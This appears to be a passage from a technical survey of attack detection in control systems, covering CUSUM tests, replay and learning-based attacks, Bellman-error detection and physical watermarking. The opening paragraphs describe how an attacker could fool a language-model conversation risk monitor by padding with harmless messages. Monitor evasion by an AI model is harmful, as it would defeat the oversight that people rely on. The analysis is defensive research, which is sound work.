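Yan and colleagues conclude that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms. But the version without CUSUM also caught more attacks, and earlier, so it may just have been more sensitive. Comparing the two versions at the same false alarm rate would settle this. The last row is odd because removing the simulations increased the false alarm rate, even though they can only add alarms to those that CUSUM raises. The simulations also help train the risk network, so the versions probably differed in more than the alarm rule.

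The proof that CUSUM is optimal, which Yan and colleagues cite, doesn't apply to their version. For a well-calibrated classifier on independent turns, the log-odds equal the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant. Subtracting the benign average removes that constant, but also removes the sum's tendency to fall in normal operation. This is the same mistake as setting the machine's drift to 0.1. It may do little harm in the largest collection of conversations, which average about five turns, but in long conversations the sum would wander and false alarms would become more common. A slightly larger drift would fix this.

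The attackers in these collections adapted to the language model but not to SafeDream. An attacker who knew about the sum could insert extremely harmless messages between the risky ones to lower it. The detector allows log-odds as low as −13.8, so if the benign average were −4, a single such message could subtract 9.8 from the sum, enough to cancel the evidence from a turn that the network rated 99.7% risky. Limiting how much one turn can lower the sum would make this harder.

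## What the defender must know that the attacker does not

Every test described so far relies on some difference between attacked and normal data, and an attacker with enough access can remove all of it. A man-in-the-middle attacker sits between the controller and the process and replaces the data sent in both directions. Suppose this attacker reads every command and knows the process exactly. For each command u, the attacker draws a next state from P(· | s, u), where s is the last state they reported, and reports it to the controller. The controller's record of commands and readings then has exactly the same distribution as in normal operation. The KL divergence between the two distributions is zero however long the record gets, so no test can beat guessing, and the attacker can meanwhile do anything with the real process.

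*Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) calls this attacker "omniscient and undetectable". A victim without a separate, uncompromised sensor needs another advantage, such as a secret or better knowledge of the process.

### Recordings, simulations and learned models

A replay attack needs the least knowledge. The attacker records normal readings and plays them back later, as Stuxnet did with its 21-second loop. A recording doesn't respond to commands, but this may not show. If the controller follows a fixed rule based on the latest reading, the replayed readings make it issue the same commands as it did during the recording, and every reading still fits the one before. Only the repetition and the joins between loops can then reveal the attack. A program that looked for exact repeats would find a 21-value loop the second time it played, but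 a longer recording or a little added noise would defeat the program.

A perfect simulation responds to commands correctly and is the undetectable case above. Between the two is a simulation from a learned model, which Khojasteh and colleagues study on a process with one state variable:

x′ = a x + u + w,

where w is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The victim knows a. The attacker doesn't, but can watch the states and commands for L steps and estimate it. The attacker then cuts the victim off and reports invented states y that follow

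y′ = â y + u + w̃,

where â is the estimate and w̃ is noise with the correct variance. When the victim subtracts its own prediction, a y + u, what remains is w̃ + (â − a) y. The error in the attacker's model therefore shifts each reading by a known multiple of the previous one, which gives the victim (â − a)² y² / (2σ²) nats per step.

After an attacker listens for L steps, the squared error of a least-squares estimate averages about σ² / (L × mean squared state). If the invented states are about as large as the real ones, the information rate is about 1/(2L) nats per step, whatever a and σ² are. After 100 steps of listening, the rate is 0.005 nats per step, and a CUSUM test designed for the attacker's exact error would take about 600 steps to detect the attack, given a mean time to false alarm of M = 10,000 steps. After 10,000 steps of listening, the delay is about 5,600 steps, more than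 half of M. Attacks on more complicated processes are easier to detect, because the rate is about p/(2L) when the attacker's model has p fitted numbers. In practice the victim doesn't know the attacker's error and would need a GLR test, which takes somewhat longer.

Khojasteh and colleagues use a weaker detector, which averages the squared prediction errors and raises an alarm if the average differs from σ² by more than a fixed tolerance (10% in their main example). An attacker whose model adds less than 10% to the variance can evade this test forever, although a test that compared each error with the previous reading would eventually detect any wrong model. Their finding that the attacker's success rate can approach 100% therefore depends partly on their choice of detector.

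In the simulations, an attacker who learned for only 8 steps succeeded more often than one who replayed a 20-step recording. The recording was too short for a fair comparison. The sample variance of 20 random numbers is within 10% of the true variance only about a quarter of the time, and looping them preserves the discrepancy. A recording of several hundred steps would have passed this test much more often.

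They also prove an upper limit on the attacker's success with any learning method. The limit rises as the eavesdropped data contain more information about a, but it is loose. In their example, a lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and the attacker succeeds if its estimate is within about 0.33 of a. An attacker who has learned nothing would succeed 37% of the time by guessing zero, while the limit for that attacker is 69%.

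The victim might make the process harder to learn by adding random noise to the commands. Khojasteh and colleagues report that the attacker's success rate fell when the noise's variance was 9 or 16 times that of the natural disturbance. This is surprising, because the attacker sees the commands, noise included. More noise makes the state vary more, which improves the attacker's estimate but magnifies the effect of the remaining error by the same factor, so the success rate should stay near 1/(2L). They warn that strong noise can speed up learning for some methods. They also propose a different signal that keeps the state small while the attacker is listening, so that the attacker learns less about a, at a higher control cost. A follow-up with the same main title, *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), examines the trade-offs between the attacker's learning, the detection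 strategy and the control cost.

### Detecting an attack without a model

The victim in these examples knows the process better than the attacker. Rani and Franceschetti consider a victim that has no model at all, a reinforcement learning agent that has only learned how valuable each action is. Its Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The value V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over all actions. The true Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation,

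Q(s, a) = E[ r + γV(s′) ],

so the value of an action equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

The agent can't calculate log-likelihood ratios, because it doesn't know the transition probabilities. But it can check whether its experience still fits its learned values, Q̂ and V̂. After each step, it calculates the Bellman error

d = Q̂(s, a) − r − γV̂(s′).

Rewards and transitions are random, so a single error is weak evidence of an attack. The agent therefore averages the errors separately for each state-action pair. It ignores pairs with too few visits and raises an alarm if the absolute value of any remaining average exceeds a threshold.

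The threshold depends on how well the agent has learned. If no entry of Q̂ is wrong by more than η, the threshold is (1 + γ)η. In normal operation, the error in Q̂(s, a) contributes at most η to the average and the error in V̂(s′) at most γη, so the average settles within (1 + γ)η of zero.

During an attack, the next states come from the attacker's model P̂. The average shifts by the attacker's value error, whose size is

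Φ(s, a) = | Σ over s′ of [ P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a) ] × [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] |.

The agent's own error can hide at most (1 + γ)η of this shift. If Φ_min is the smallest value error of any pair, every average during the attack is therefore at least Φ_min − (1 + γ)η. The agent can be sure of detecting the attack, without false alarms in the long run, if

Φ_min > 2(1 + γ)η.

Rani and Franceschetti call this the information advantage condition. One (1 + γ)η term accounts for the agent's error in normal operation, and the other accounts for its error under attack.

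On the machine with γ = 0.95, the good state has a value of 18.1 and the bad state 17.1. If the attacker's simulation produces good results 85% of the time instead of 90%, the value error is 0.05 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.0475. To meet the condition, the agent must then know its values to within 0.012, which is less than a tenth of a percent of either value. If the agent's values are off by 0.1, the value error must exceed 0.39. A simulation that produces good results only 50% of the time still falls just short, with an error of 0.38.

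The condition is stricter than necessary. The alarm uses the largest average, so one frequently visited pair with a large value error is enough to trigger it. The condition applies to the smallest error to cover the case where the agent visits only the least revealing pair. The agent's own errors may also largely cancel. For example, if every learned value is 0.1 too high, the average Bellman error in normal operation is only 0.1 − 0.095 = 0.005. An agent could also record its average errors during a period it knows to be safe and look for changes from them. This would remove most of its own learning error, leaving the amount of safe data as the main limit.

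### How long the agent must learn

An attacker who estimates the transition probabilities by counting observed moves has a value error that shrinks as 1/√t_b, where t_b is the time spent eavesdropping. Rani and Franceschetti prove that no unbiased estimate does better at keeping this error small. The agent's error shrinks as the inverse square root of its own learning time t_a, so to stay ahead it needs a learning time proportional to the attacker's:

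t_a ∝ t_b (1 + γ)² / (1 − γ)³.

The proof that no detection method can improve on proportional growth assumes the information advantage condition, so it doesn't cover tests that work differently. Proportional growth is still plausible for those tests, because the error in a reference drawn from safe data also shrinks as the inverse square root of the reference's length.

The expression that multiplies t_b grows with the discount factor γ, from about 9 at γ = 0.4 to about 30,000 at γ = 0.95. The formula omits constants, so these values don't give exact ratios of learning times, but an agent that plans far ahead clearly needs a much longer head start.

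The experiment uses γ = 0.4. An agent moves along a line of 11 positions and earns the most in the middle. Each move goes as intended 60% of the time and otherwise misses by one or two positions. In the first test, the agent learned from 5,000 steps and the attacker from 1,000. The largest average error stayed below the threshold in normal operation and settled above it under attack. Rani and Franceschetti then varied both learning times, running 1,000 trials for each combination. A roughly straight line separated the combinations where the agent usually detected the attack from those where it usually didn't, as the theory predicts.

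This is good evidence for proportional growth in a small process with a short planning horizon. It also shows how cautious the condition is, since the test worked even though Φ_min is zero. Φ_min is zero because the agent can never leave the two end positions, so an attacker who has seen one action tried there models that action perfectly. The test still worked because other positions had larger errors.

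### Equal values and slow averages

The test cannot detect a wrong model that leaves the values unchanged. Suppose half of the machine's bad results are scratches and half are dents, and both are worth the same. An attacker who reports only scratches has a badly wrong model, but the value error is zero, so further learning won't help the agent detect the attack. A victim that counts the two kinds could detect it easily. If it raises an alarm after nine scratches without a dent, the mean time to false alarm is 10,220 steps and the mean detection delay is 90 steps. An agent could watch some features of the state that don't affect its rewards, but it would then have to learn a little of the model it was supposed to do without.

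Rani and Franceschetti also let the attacker switch the attack on and off. If the attack runs for a fraction f of the time, the average shifts by f times as much, and the condition becomes f × Φ_min > 2(1 + γ)η. An attacker can therefore evade the guarantee by attacking rarely enough that this condition fails.

The guarantees concern what happens eventually and put no limit on the delay. Because each average includes the whole record, a long period of normal operation dilutes the evidence of an attack. For example, an agent with η = 0.01 has a threshold of 0.0195. If the agent's own error adds nothing to the average, the attacker with 85% good results sets off the alarm only once attacked steps make up 41% of the record. After a year of normal operation, that takes more than eight months of attack. Running CUSUM on the Bellman errors of each pair would prevent this dilution, because the statistic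 discards old evidence of normal operation.

### Watermarks

A defender can also gain an advantage by adding a small random signal, called a watermark, to its commands and keeping the values secret. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed this in 2009 as a defence against replay attacks, in which the attacker replaces true readings with recorded ones. The process responds to the watermark, so true readings show its effect. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) explains that the defender checks whether the system responds as its model predicts. Recorded readings show only the effect of an old watermark.

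The one-variable process shows what a watermark gains and costs. Suppose the sensor is exact and the controller removes each deviation in one step, but adds a watermark e with variance σₑ²:

u = −a x + e, so x′ = e + w.

The victim knows e and subtracts it from the next reading. In normal operation this leaves w, which has variance σ² and is unrelated to e. During a replay, the reading is an old e plus an old w. After subtracting the current e, the victim is left with a quantity that has mean −e and variance σ² + σₑ². Let s = σₑ²/σ² be the strength of the watermark relative to the natural disturbance. Averaged over e, the KL divergence between these two Gaussian distributions gives an information rate of

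I = s − ½ ln(1 + s).

The rate is zero without a watermark and about s/2 with a weak one. The drawback is that the watermark raises the variance of the state from σ² to σ²(1 + s). The defender knows what a replay would look like, because it has the statistics of normal operation, and so can use CUSUM without fitting a model of the attack.

The table uses M = 10,000 and the approximate delay formulas for weak attacks. The last column is for a victim that tests only whether the prediction errors are too large, without comparing them with the watermark.

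| Rise in the state's variance | Information rate | Mean detection delay | Delay if the test ignores the watermark's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 600 steps | 4,600 steps |
| 10% | 0.052 | 100 steps | 390 steps |
| 30% | 0.169 | 37 steps | 80 steps |
| 100% | 0.653 | 11 steps | 15 steps |

For a weak watermark, most of the evidence comes from the comparison with e. Without that comparison, the information rate is only about s² instead of s/2.

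The best watermark strength depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do. Suppose a replay attack starts once in a million steps on average and does 100σ² of damage per step while it lasts. Without a watermark, the attack continues until the next false alarm, about 10,000 steps later, so the average loss is 1σ² per step of operation. The best watermark raises the variance by about 2.5% and detects the attack in about 306 steps. This reduces the total loss to about 0.056σ² per step of operation, split almost equally between the watermark and the attacks. A watermark that raises the variance by 10% would detect attacks three times as fast, but the total loss would be twice as high.

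An attacker who knows the process but not the watermark can do slightly better than replay by inventing readings with variance σ² instead of σ² + σₑ². This lowers the information rate to s/2, the lowest rate any variance can achieve. At s = 0.1, the rate is 0.050, compared with 0.052 for replay.

### Delays and costs in larger systems

In *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Physical Watermarking* (2021), Naha, Teixeira and colleagues extend the CUSUM test to systems with several variables and noisy sensors. They assume the attacker knows the system and replaces the sensor readings with invented ones, but can't see the commands. The test uses the innovations and the watermark together, as in the earlier *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018). They measure how much the watermark worsens control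 by the rise in a weighted sum of squared states and commands, and show that this rise is proportional to the watermark's variance.

For systems with several commands and one measurement, they show that the best watermark varies in a single direction, moving all the commands in fixed proportions. In their optimal test, evidence and cost both grow linearly with the watermark's variance, so it makes sense to put all the variance in the direction that provides the most evidence per unit of cost.

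Naha and colleagues test this on a simulated system with two commands that is unstable without control. For the same theoretical delay, a test that uses only the innovations needs a watermark with about 1.64 times the cost of the one the joint test needs. An equal watermark on both commands has about 4.36 times the cost of the optimised one. They describe these as reductions of 64% and 336%, but they divide by the smaller cost. Relative to the larger cost, the reductions are 39% and 77%.

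*Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to recordings. On a model of four connected water tanks, the detection delay rises sharply once the watermark's variance falls below about 0.29 on each of the two inputs. The delay behaves similarly in the one-variable example, where it is roughly inversely proportional to the variance. At equal cost, the paper's CUSUM test is also faster than the test in *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015), which evaluates each step separately. If a command takes several steps to reach the sensor, the test should compare each innovation with the watermark from that many steps earlier.

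### The cost of constant excitation

The main practical objection to watermarks is that they degrade control performance all the time, while attacks are rare. *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2022) proposes a policy that uses the watermark only when there is some suspicion of an attack. As in Shiryaev's test, the victim tracks the probability that an attack has begun. When this probability passes a first threshold, the victim adds a watermark to the next command. When it passes a second, higher threshold, the victim raises the alarm. Naha and colleagues find that this policy greatly reduces the loss of control performance for a relatively small increase in detection delay.

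In the one-variable example, an attacker who invents the least detectable readings gives the victim s/2 nats of evidence at each step. The total evidence therefore depends on the total watermark variance after the attack begins, however the victim spreads it over time. A constant watermark uses nearly all of its variance before the attack begins.

While the watermark is off, the test can detect invented readings if their statistics are slightly wrong. A good replay gives no evidence, so the victim's estimated probability of an attack rises only because time passes. If the victim assumes a 0.1% chance of an attack starting at each step, this estimate rises from zero to 5% in about 51 steps. The policy then amounts to regular spot checks, which still use less excitation than a constant watermark. However, their frequency depends on the assumed attack rate, which is a guess.

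Other proposals change the watermark. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) designs the controller and the watermark together instead of adding noise to a finished controller. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) replaces the added noise with a randomly delayed copy of the estimated state. The paper describes this approach as promising for both detection and performance, but much harder to analyse. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) deals with a defender who must learn the system's parameters while choosing the watermark.

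The sensor can also add a watermark to its readings, which the controller checks and then removes. This does not degrade control performance, but as Naha and colleagues point out, it fails if the attacker reaches the data before the sensor adds the watermark.

### Attackers who learn the watermark

A watermark on the commands is useless against an attacker who can read them. Khojasteh and colleagues note that their attacker reads each command before inventing the next state, so the invented state includes the effect the watermark should have. The defender must therefore keep the attacker from reading the commands, for instance by encrypting them.

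Even then, an attacker who can read and alter the sensor data can get the echo from the true readings, using the imaginary plant from Khazraei and Pajic's attack on unstable systems. Let g be the gap between the true state x and the reported state y. If the attacker subtracts a g from the next true reading x′, the report is

y′ = a x + u + w − a(x − y) = a y + u + w.

This is exactly what the victim expects. It includes the effect of the current watermark, which is part of u, even though the attacker never learns the watermark's value. Each step multiplies the gap by a, so if a = 1.1, the gap grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps. The victim would need a reading of the true state that the attacker can't alter.
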